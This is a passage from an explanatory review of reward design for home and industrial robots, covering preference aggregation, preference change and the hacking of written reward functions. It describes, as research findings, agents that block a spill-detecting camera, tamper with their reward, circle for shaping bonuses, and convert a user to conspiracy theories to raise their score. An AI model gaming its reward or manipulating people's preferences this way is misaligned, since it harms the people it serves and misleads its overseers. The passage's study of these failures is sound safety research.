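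One way to include everyone is to add up what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out the usual justification, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that the people and the AI system all satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that the people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers any outcome that everyone prefers. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum:

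$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

Here x is an outcome, U₁(x) is its utility to the first person, and w₁ is that person's weight. Suppose filming raises the owner's utility by 3 and lowers the guest's and the care worker's by 2 each. With equal weights of 1, the total is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the camera should be off. If the guest and the care worker each have half the owner's weight, the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the camera should stay on. Harsanyi needed a separate argument for equal weights, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that comparing one person's utility with another's needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

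Voting avoids these comparisons, but nine guests who don't mind the camera would outvote one who is hiding from a violent former partner. Social choice theorists have also proved that any rule that combines individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking violates some mild condition of reasonableness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest it may be better to give more say to the people most exposed to harm, or even to decide by the strongest objection.

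Gabriel also discusses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Someone who might be the owner, the guest or the care worker would probably want to know where the cameras are and how to switch them off. That is a guess about a hypothetical choice, but designers can also ask real guests and care workers.

### How much do people disagree?

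In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) tested whether people mean the same thing by "respect". Twenty-one participants watched a simulated agent pick apples and collect rubbish on a 6 by 6 grid containing its own orchard and those of three other agents. They explained in a chat whether its behaviour was respectful. A language model guessed at their reasons, suggested other features to consider, and then used the conversation to predict their judgements. All participants also labelled the same 50 trajectories.

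The participants used 12 features between them, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or took others' apples. Only two participants used the same set. Agreement on the labels was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336 (0.23 in the paper's discussion), where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A neural network trained on everyone's labels scored 48% at predicting individual judgements, while guessing would score 50%. Networks each trained on one person's labels averaged 59%, and the models based on the conversations averaged 68%.

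Pooling worked better in a second study, in which nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash. These participants agreed with each other more than those in the first study had, with a kappa of 0.46. The pooled network scored 77%, close to the 79% average for individual networks. The conversation-based models scored 65%, but they used far fewer examples. Both studies were small and recruited from one university, and neither used the rewards to train an agent. They support the claim that people can mean different things by one word, but they don't show that a robot with individual rewards would treat anyone better.

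People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who decided, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair came up again, participants changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some changes may come from reflection and others from tiredness. Only reflection is a good reason to change what an AI system does, but a designer cannot tell the two apart from a list of choices alone.

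### Preferences that the robot changes

Many participants in the respect study revised their definitions during the exercise, some because of the language model's suggestions. That may have helped them think, but it means a tool for finding out people's preferences can also change them. A robot that lives with someone has far more opportunity to change their preferences.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting a person's reward function depend on his "cognitive state" θ, which includes his preferences, beliefs and emotions. One natural objective is to score each moment by the person's state at that moment and add up the scores:

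$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

Here H is the number of steps, s and a are situations and actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. In the paper's example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. After three steps the total is +100, so the best policy under this objective is to convert him. A home robot could similarly change what a man wants without lying to him, by waiting on him until he no longer wants to get up.

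Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | How it judges the AI's behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By preferences at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | By preferences at the end | Ignores the person's earlier objections |
| Initial | By preferences at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
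| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on those |
| Constrained real-time | By preferences at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic | By the next step only | Limits ability and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences treated as correct | Someone has to choose the set |
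| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person must find it at least as good as inaction | May allow only inaction |

The choice of objective affects the whisky case too. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. If the man had told the robot in January to stop him at three drinks, a robot that followed his initial preferences would refuse to pour a fourth, while one that followed his current preferences would pour it.

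In these deliberately simple examples, the designer knows a person's possible preferences and how they change. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail in a real home. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a settled theory of whether a person's earlier or later preferences count.

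### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct them from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence, sometimes poor evidence, of what matters to someone. Someone may not have decided whether a little more safety is worth a little less privacy, and any single number for that trade-off would then misrepresent their view. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that satisfied preferences do not show whether a system has respected people or shaped what they want.

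A defender of preferences can reply that designers should use better ones, such as those a person would hold after learning more and thinking it over. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. They don't think it works when someone's values themselves change, for example when he takes up a new way of life, because his new preferences may be no better informed than his old ones.

Another reply is that people disagree about norms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree much more easily on rules for a role than on a scale for ranking every outcome. Where people do not agree, designers could use norms that people would hypothetically agree to, or let users choose for themselves if their choices place little burden on others. Letting users choose helps less with the camera, because it also burdens the guest and the care worker. Norms also change, and *AI Value Alignment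 for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system trained on judgements collected once keeps optimising for the norms of that time.

Designers would still learn about norms by asking people to judge behaviour, but they would ask questions like "Which of these would a good carer do?" instead of "Which of these would you like?" The man with the whisky might answer those two questions differently.

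### Defining benefit and measuring it

Even if everyone agreed that the robot should protect the man's health, friendships and independence, its designers would still need measurable stand-ins for all three. Gabriel notes that researchers can collect data on what contributes to wellbeing, but a home robot can measure only what its sensors detect, such as steps, swallowed tablets and the length of phone calls. The length of a call doesn't show whether the man was talking to a close friend or arguing with an insurance company. His health may take months to change, and for reasons unrelated to the robot.

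Disagreement and poor measurement need different remedies. The household could vote on how much the father's independence matters, but the robot would still need a way to measure it. A better microphone might help the robot tell whether a caller is a friend or an insurer, but it would not settle whether the robot may listen to the father's calls.

### Is it enough to agree on clear harms?

A designer might reply that most of this can wait, because it is enough to agree on clear harms, such as scalding someone's hand, and on the task itself, such as bringing tea to someone who ordered it. Gabriel calls a similar position minimalist, because it ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes without looking for the best scheme. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single numerical reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh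 quality against cost.

This is a good answer for a robot with a narrow job, and it covers much of what a home robot does, but it doesn't resolve the three harder cases. Pouring whisky is the robot's task, and one more glass may not be a clear harm, although four every night could be. The father would call putting the tablet in his tea a harm, but the daughter would think he was harmed by going without it. In the camera case, the owner and the guest disagree about whether there is any harm.

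Such disputes can be hard to see when people agree on general principles. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found they converged on five principles, including privacy and fairness, but that people differed substantially in how they interpreted these principles and thought they should apply.

Agreement on clear harms therefore sets some firm limits for a home robot, but someone still has to choose its default behaviour within them, even if the default is to ask. That choice will need revision. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests periodically asking affected people for their preferences, though how to balance majority rule against protection for minorities remains an open research problem. Lambert and colleagues propose that designers keep a Reward Report, a record of what a system optimises, how it may affect different groups, and what has changed since its release. A home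 robot's report could record that its makers had consulted owners, but not guests or care workers, about the camera.

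## Why do written reward functions produce unwanted behaviour?

Even if everyone in a household agrees on what the drink robot should do, its designers have to express that agreement in numbers, and a robot that maximises those numbers may do something nobody wanted. This is called reward hacking, and the nearly empty cup was an example. Knox and colleagues think the name unfairly accuses the learner of cheating, when it has correctly optimised a flawed reward function. The designers may have left something out, measured the wrong thing, weighted the terms badly, rewarded progress that the robot can repeat for ever, or misjudged what the robot can do.

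### A missing term

The drink robot's reward has terms for delivery, time and spills, but none for the vase on the hall table. Suppose the quickest route passes so close to the table that the robot knocks the vase off on one trip in ten. Walking around the table would take two seconds longer and reduce the reward by 0.1 points, while breaking the vase doesn't change the reward, so the robot takes the quick route. Researchers call such damage a side effect.

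If a reward function leaves out something people care about, the robot will give up any amount of it for a small gain in what the function includes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a reward that covers only some of what people care about can have arbitrarily bad results. The proof assumes that each further gain is worth less to people than the last and requires them to give up more of something else.

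The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything in a home that a robot might damage. Knox and colleagues mention a proposal to penalise the robot for its impact on its surroundings in general. This would cover the vase without naming it, but it might also discourage the robot from moving a chair out of someone's way.

### A term that measures the wrong thing

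If the designers detect spills with a camera that points at the floor, a robot can spill tea without losing points by holding its tray in front of the camera. Skalse and colleagues describe a similar case from 2017. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, and the learned reward function scored this as a success.

A heavier penalty makes this problem worse, because doubling the penalty for a detected spill also doubles the robot's incentive to block the camera. The designers need a better measurement, such as the weight of the cup before and after the trip. Even then, a robot might interfere with the scale or the memory that stores its rewards. Researchers call this reward tampering, and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

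### Weights that imply a bad trade-off

A reward function can include the right terms, measure them correctly and still weigh them badly. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points for a crash. A parked car earns 0. If a car crashes once every d kilometres on average, its return per kilometre is

$$1-\frac{100}{d}$$

Driving with one crash per 100 km scores 0, the same as staying parked. Knox and colleagues call such a break-even point an indifference point.

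| Distance per crash | Return over 1,000 km |
|---|---|
| 50 km | −1,000 |
| 100 km | 0 |
| 200 km | 500 |
| 10,000 km | 990 |
| 100,000 km | 999 |

Most people would rather leave a car parked than let it crash every 200 km, but this reward function scores the crashing car higher. It also barely rewards making a fairly safe car safer. Going from one crash per 10,000 km to one per 100,000 km raises the return by less than 1%, so the car would give up that improvement to drive 1% farther in the same time.

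If the designers want the car to stay parked unless it can drive 500,000 km per crash, they need a penalty of 500,000 points. They also have to check that the learning algorithm doesn't clip rewards to a fixed range, a problem that Knox lists. If it clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, a crash would subtract only as many points as driving a kilometre adds.

Knox and colleagues applied this test to published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and could calculate the necessary returns for nine reward functions. They first compared a parked car with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. For example, a car that earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 point for crashing finishes with 3 points, while the parked car finishes with 0.

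Knox and colleagues then worked out how many kilometres per crash a car had to drive before each of the nine reward functions scored driving higher than staying parked. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked car. Their estimate of that driver's crash rate is rough, and one of the nine functions came from a racing game, to which real safety standards don't apply.

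Designers might defend small penalties because large ones can stop a car from learning. A beginner crashes often, so if the penalty for a crash is very large, the car may correctly learn that it should not drive and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The designers would then decide how bad a crash is separately from what helps a beginner learn.

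### Bonuses for progress

Designers often add rewards for intermediate progress, known as reward shaping, so that an untrained agent receives some reward before it first completes the task. As in Knox's gridworld, the agent may then be able to collect rewards forever without finishing. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent steering a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to a goal. It learned to ride in circles around the goal and keep collecting rewards.

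Of the 19 driving papers, 13 clearly used shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised it for changing lanes. That penalty would discourage the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 closely, and none of the eight explained how its shaping rewards differed from its true rewards or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

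Ng, Harada and Russell published a safer method in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher in more promising situations. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The robot gains points when it moves to a more promising situation and loses them when it goes back. Suppose the potential is 0 in the kitchen, 3 in the hallway and 5 at the living-room door, and there is no discounting. The table compares potential-based shaping with a bonus that only rewards getting closer.

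| Move | Bonus for getting closer | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hallway | +3 | +3 |
| Hallway to door | +2 | +2 |
| Door to hallway | 0 | −2 |
| Hallway to kitchen | 0 | −3 |
| Whole loop | +5 | 0 |

If the loop takes 60 seconds, the robot loses 3 points for time. With the simple bonus, it still gains 2 points per lap, so it could circle for ever. With potential-based shaping, it loses 3 points per lap, as it would without shaping.

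This works for any loop because the potentials in the middle cancel out. Over a trajectory of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Without discounting, a loop that ends where it started adds 0 to the total reward. If the designers also set the potential to 0 at the end of every run, however the run ends, the total added over a run is always −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. All policies that start from the same state then gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

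The theorem does not guarantee that the original reward was right. If the best policy under the original reward is to carry a nearly empty cup, the best policy under the shaped reward is too. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning, since a potential that is high in a dead end can slow learning. Knox adds that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions. One is that the learner stores a separate estimate for every situation, whereas most modern robots use neural networks that generalise between situations. Shaping may then affect which imperfect policy the robot ends up with, even though the best policy stays the same.

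### Means treated as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a small bonus for a useful step can do a lot of harm in some environments. Their example has three situations: a common one, a step on the way to the goal, and the goal itself.

For example, suppose a robot delivers meals in a care home. It earns 0 points while it waits in the kitchen, and at each step there is a 1 in 100 chance that a meal is ready and it picks up the tray. It loses 1 point for each step it holds the tray, because the food gets cold. It earns 100 points for delivering the meal, then goes back to waiting. If it always delivers at once, it averages about 0.97 points per step.

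Suppose the designers see that the robot must hold a tray before it can deliver one, so they give it 5 points for each step it spends holding a tray. Prompt delivery now averages about 1.03 points per step, but standing still with the tray earns 5. The robot therefore picks up the first meal and never delivers it. Under the original reward, it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible average.

Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens however slightly the reward function mixes the value of a step with the reward for the goal, provided the goal is valuable enough and opportunities to reach it are rare enough. They expect trouble in other environments where the robot cannot often reach the most rewarding situations but can stay indefinitely in a situation that is useful as a step but bad in itself. The theorem covers only the three-situation example, but they point to similar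 behaviour in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

Potential-based shaping would avoid the tray problem because the robot would get points once for picking up the tray and nothing for continuing to hold it.

### Wrong beliefs about the robot

When designers write a reward function, they predict what the robot will do with it based on their beliefs about the robot. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) therefore distinguishes the designer's model of the task from the robot's. A designer accepts a reward function if every policy she predicts it will produce would meet her expectations in her model. The reward function is misspecified if a policy optimal for the actual robot fails to meet her expectations.

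In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing more after either. The designer has mixed up the switches, so she rewards the wrong press. If someone showed her a reward function that worked, she would reject it because she would believe it leads to the unsafe state. They conclude that sometimes no reward function can both satisfy the designer and work on the robot.

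This example depends on rewarding the press itself. If the designer could reward the robot for arriving in the safe state, it would press whichever switch led there, which is another argument for rewarding outcomes. But that doesn't help when she leaves out an outcome because she thinks the robot can't cause it. If she believes the drink robot's arm is too short to reach the hob, she won't include a penalty for pulling down a hot pan, and she probably won't test for it. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot should use the reward function as a clue to what the designer expects, and ask her when it is unsure.

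### What trial and error does to a reward function

Most designers look for these mistakes by training a robot, watching it, and adjusting the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. All eight groups of driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same.

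Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid, where a thirsty agent cannot eat. The agent had 200 steps and a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

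Even in this simple world, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. Booth and colleagues found that experts tended to judge how good each situation was compared with the others, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. For example, a designer might give the drink robot 1 point per second in the hallway, 2 points per second in the living room, and 10 points for handing over the drink, which ends the run. The order looks sensible, but the robot can earn 7,200 points by waiting in the living room for an hour instead of handing over the drink.

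The study also found that 68% of the experts overfitted their reward function to their algorithm or its settings: it did better than some other reward function in their own set-up but worse across a wider range of set-ups. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions while changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm. The rankings were largely uncorrelated from one set-up to another. A reward function that works in the lab may therefore stop working when an engineer upgrades the learning algorithm, even if the robot and the task stay the same.

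### Can a proxy be safe to maximise?

Skalse and colleagues ask when improving a robot's score on a proxy could never make its behaviour worse. They compare the proxy with a "true" reward function, which is assumed to capture the intended objective perfectly. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{1}(\pi)<J_{1}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{2}(\pi)>J_{2}(\pi')$$

Here J₁ is a policy's expected return under the proxy and J₂ is its expected return under the true reward. Switching from π to π′ would therefore raise the robot's expected return under the proxy but lower it under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

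Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the written reward function, or proxy, rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner gets 1 point instead of 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room.

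This safety disappears if the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of cleaning the attic each day and never cleans the kitchen, while another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy gives the first policy an average of 0.5 points a day and the second 0, even though the second is worth more to the owner (1 point a day, compared with 0.5 for the first).

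The main result generalises this. If the robot can use any policy, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score. This is because the robot can use chance to shift any small share of its effort from one activity to another. If the two reward functions differ in the relative weights they give these activities, some shift will raise the return under one function and lower it under the other.

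The result rules out a general guarantee, but a hackable proxy can still work well because training might never reach the harmful policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative for this reason. They also prove that for any finite set of policies, at least one useful pair of reward functions is unhackable.

### Why better learning can make things worse

A clumsy robot that serves drinks can raise its score by learning not to trip, which also benefits the person waiting. Once it walks well, it can only raise its score further in other ways, such as pouring less tea. The reward function has not changed, but the robot is now capable enough to find behaviour that the function wrongly rewards.

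Skalse and colleagues report that in 2022, Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for several simulated environments, and that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments, the true reward first rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who stopped watching before the collapse would have seen only improvement. Better optimisation can also produce new behaviour. In one simulation that Skalse and colleagues mention, a running robot learned to cartwheel so effectively that it broke the simulator.

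More recent research tries to limit the damage by keeping learned policies close to familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters, and reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy then earns less true reward than the base policy. Outside those situations, the proxy can be completely wrong. A driving reward might work well on the road and badly on the pavement, where people rarely drive but a learning car might.

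Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prepare for the worst case. Their algorithm considers every possible true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy, and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable one. In simplified notation, it maximises

$$r\,P(\pi)-\sqrt{1-r^{2}}\,\sqrt{D(\pi)-P(\pi)^{2}}$$

P(π) is the policy's average proxy reward, scaled so that the base policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. D(π) measures how far the policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. A high proxy score therefore counts for less if the robot achieves it through unfamiliar behaviour. The penalty has about half the weight of the proxy score when r is 0.9, and more than three times the weight when r is 0.3.

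Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering gridworld, and language model training. It had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that also penalises unfamiliar behaviour, and it remained competitive on the true reward. A variant that assumes a known list of relevant outcomes did less well when the true reward depended on outcomes missing from the list, so omissions remain a problem. Researchers also have no principled way yet to choose r. None of the tests used a physical robot, and a home robot would first need a base policy that people found acceptable.

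### Can designers fix these failures as they find them?

Many of these failures are ordinary bugs that designers can fix when they appear. If the drink robot circles in the hallway, someone will notice within minutes and can change the reward before the robot enters a home. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers had already removed them through trial and error.

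Watching a robot can also teach designers what they want. When it delivers a nearly empty cup, they realise that the amount of tea matters and can add a term for it. Knox and colleagues approve of this kind of revision. They also accept tuning shaping rewards if designers keep these separate from the true reward, but they object to changing the definition of success just to help one algorithm learn.

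Iteration is less reliable when a failure occurs only in situations that the tests don't include. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that designers write rewards with particular scenarios in mind, but robots later encounter others, such as new kinds of terrain. Choosing the tests that look hardest doesn't solve this. In simulations for *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), an autonomous vehicle crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, although such environments were easy by simple measures of difficulty.

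A failure can also go unnoticed during testing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies automated trial and error, in which a language model writes a reward function, a policy trains on it, and the model then revises the function. One simulated care robot learned to scratch a patient's itching arm and scored well on the task's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

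Watching videos of the robots was an unreliable way to check their behaviour. Two of the researchers rated from videos how fully the robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores on manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks, where success can depend on forces that a video doesn't show. Two raters are too few to measure how often people miss such failures, but the evidence of excessive force doesn't depend on their ratings.

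Designers could measure the force and penalise it, or set a firm limit on it outside the reward. They can also check a reward function against people's preferences before training. Muslimani and colleagues, who developed a measure for this, warn that it may mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what people believe. Each fix deals only with a problem someone has thought of. Marklund and colleagues make a similar point about rewarding means as ends. After designers remove one such reward, the system may exploit another.

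Designers may also change the optimiser after testing. Knox and colleagues suspect that people typically train a policy for longer once they have settled on a reward function than they did while adjusting it. The final policy may then exploit flaws in the reward function that did not show up in shorter training. A drink robot that carried full cups in every test could learn to pour less tea during the longer run, or later, if it continues learning in someone's home.

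## When is a simple reward function enough?

If the drink robot's only reward were 1 point per delivery, it could scald people and break vases without penalty. But an industrial arm that pushes pegs into holes can do well with an equally crude reward. Before the arm starts learning, its engineers use fixtures, fences, speed limits and inspection to deal with most of what could go wrong, so the reward has much less to cover.

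### A peg-insertion cell

Suppose a robot arm has to push a steel peg into a hole in a metal block, which a fixture holds still. The arm starts each attempt with the peg in its gripper, at a random point a few centimetres from the hole, and has ten seconds to insert it. Ten times a second, the policy receives images from two cameras on the arm's wrist, along with the gripper's position, speed and contact forces, and chooses a small movement. The reward is 1 when the peg is fully in the hole, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step.

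Researchers call such a reward sparse because it comes only at success or failure, whereas a dense reward comes at nearly every step. The designers have no weights to choose. Without discounting, a policy's expected return in this cell is its probability of success, so a policy that seats nine pegs out of ten scores 0.9.

Rewarding a robot arm for seating a peg in a hole requires a way to detect that the peg is seated. The arm's joint sensors show how low the gripper is, but if the peg slips upwards in the gripper, the gripper can reach the right height while the peg still sticks out. A switch at the bottom of the hole would detect this, and a classifier, a program that learns to tell images of seated pegs from images of unseated ones, might too. After each attempt, a fixed script pulls the peg out and moves the arm to a new starting point. If the arm drops the peg, a worker puts it back.

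The policy outputs a target position instead of driving the motors directly, and a conventional controller moves the gripper as if a spring joined it to that target. The controller limits how far the target can be from the gripper, which limits how hard the arm can push. Further limits keep the gripper inside a small space above the block, so the arm can't swing across the room, though it can still jam the peg or scratch the rim.

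Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a similar set-up to teach a robot arm to push a memory card into a computer's motherboard (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*).

### Five conditions

A reward of 1 or 0 is enough in this cell because five conditions hold. Each condition means the cell's builders have already handled part of making the robot's behaviour beneficial, so the reward function doesn't have to.

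1. Success is measurable. The product's designers decided what a good fit is when they drew the part. *Play2Perfect* (2026), a study of robot hands, takes its success rewards directly from the final part positions in the design file.
2. The situations are few and known. The arm meets one kind of peg and one kind of block, so nobody has to say how it should behave around a cat.
3. The arm's reach, speed and force have limits. This rules out most side effects, and the reward needs no penalty for a vase that the arm can't reach.
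4. The cell keeps people out or detects them. The builders have dealt with injury by means of a fence, a door switch or a scanner.
5. Failures are cheap and repeatable. A jammed peg costs a few seconds, so the arm can fail thousands of times while it learns, and giving every failure the same 0 does little harm.

Under these conditions, the robot's attempts differ mainly in whether the peg ends up in the hole, so a reward with only two values can rank them much as people would. The owners have also decided that the product is worth making. The reward doesn't measure this, so it would be the same for a ventilator as for a landmine.

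### What rewards have real systems used?

Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL, gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for unnecessary gripper actions in tasks that involved grasping. For most tasks, a classifier detected success from camera images. Operators controlled the robot manually to collect the classifier's training data, typically 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes. The robot then received 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person took over with a 3D mouse when it got stuck.

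After an hour and a half of training, the arm inserted the memory card in 100 out of 100 trials, taking 4.8 seconds on average. A policy that learned by imitation, with a similar amount of human help, succeeded in 29 out of 100 and took 8.3 seconds. The reward had no term for speed, but Luo and colleagues discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. At ten steps a second, a success after 4.8 seconds was therefore worth about 0.24 at the start of the attempt, compared with about 0.08 for one after 8.3 seconds.

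The reward alone did not achieve this. On the three tasks where Luo and colleagues removed both the demonstrations and the corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted a panel to a car dashboard. A robot that never succeeds never receives the reward of 1, so it has nothing to learn from. *ATG-MoE* (2026), which teaches assembly from demonstrations instead, lists sparse rewards among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning in industry. Human help lets the robot reach the reward without changing the definition of success, whereas careless reward shaping can change it.

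Another way round it is to practise on an enormous scale in simulation. Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNIST*, trained one policy on a standard test board with 20 assembly tasks, including pegs, gears, connectors and nuts. Their reward was

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{succ}}-c\left(\|a_t\|^2+\|\dot q_t\|^2+\|\tau_t\|^2\right)$$

The success term is 1 when the part is within 1 mm of its final position, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the reward penalises large actions a, fast joint movements q̇ and high torques τ, scaled by a constant c. The policy got no demonstrations and no reward for progress. Instead, many attempts began with the part already in the gripper or partly in place, and training favoured starting points from which the policy succeeded about half the time. The policy reached 98.2% success in training. It also learned three precise tasks that single-task policies rarely solved.

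In simulation, this reward needs no camera or classifier, and failures damage nothing. The policy learned to turn a connector round by pressing it against the board. Doing this with a real product could scratch the casing, but the success term would still be 1.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has used people to detect success. In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues gave a real robot a reward of 1 at the end of each attempt if a supervisor judged it successful, and 0 if not. After at most a few hours of practice, the robot's success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65%. The other tasks were fastening zip ties and plugging in chargers and network cables.

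The company's work on cardboard boxes comes closer to production. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a robot to fold a flat sheet into a box, label it and place it in a crate, for real packaging in a factory. They used this reward:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step, after success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, after failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

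People judged several aspects of each attempt's quality, and the researchers combined these judgements into a single label of success or failure. The robot practised in two rounds, each with 600 attempts on its own and 360 in which an expert could step in. Afterwards it completed about twice as many boxes per hour. It folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time, and most of its failures came from running out of time.

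Even this reward involves a trade-off between speed and reliability. Suppose a step lasts one second, and a careful policy takes 400 seconds per box and fails 5% of the time, while a hasty one takes 300 seconds and fails 10% of the time. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the hasty policy saves 100 points on time and loses an extra 0.05 × C_fail on average, so it scores higher whenever C_fail is below 2,000. A factory can estimate C_fail from the price of cardboard and the value of an hour, but the penalty for scalding someone's hand can't be worked out from prices in the same way.

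People can also judge the quality of a robot's work with a verdict of only 1 or 0. In another test, Amin and colleagues kept the same reward formula but counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up. The starting policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of practice under the stricter rule, without demonstrations or corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

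### What do the safety standards add?

None of these rewards measures whether the robot hurts anyone. Factories rely on safety engineering for that. The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the whole application, including the cell, the tool and the workpiece. The current edition, from 2025, also incorporates guidance on shared workspaces that ISO had published separately in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066.

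Whoever builds the cell has to work out who could get hurt, including people who clean or repair it, and then reduce those risks. A fence with a switch on its door is the simplest answer. Where people and robots share a space, the builder can use separation monitoring, in which sensors track people and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

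$$S=v_h(t_r+t_s)+v_r t_r+d_s+m$$

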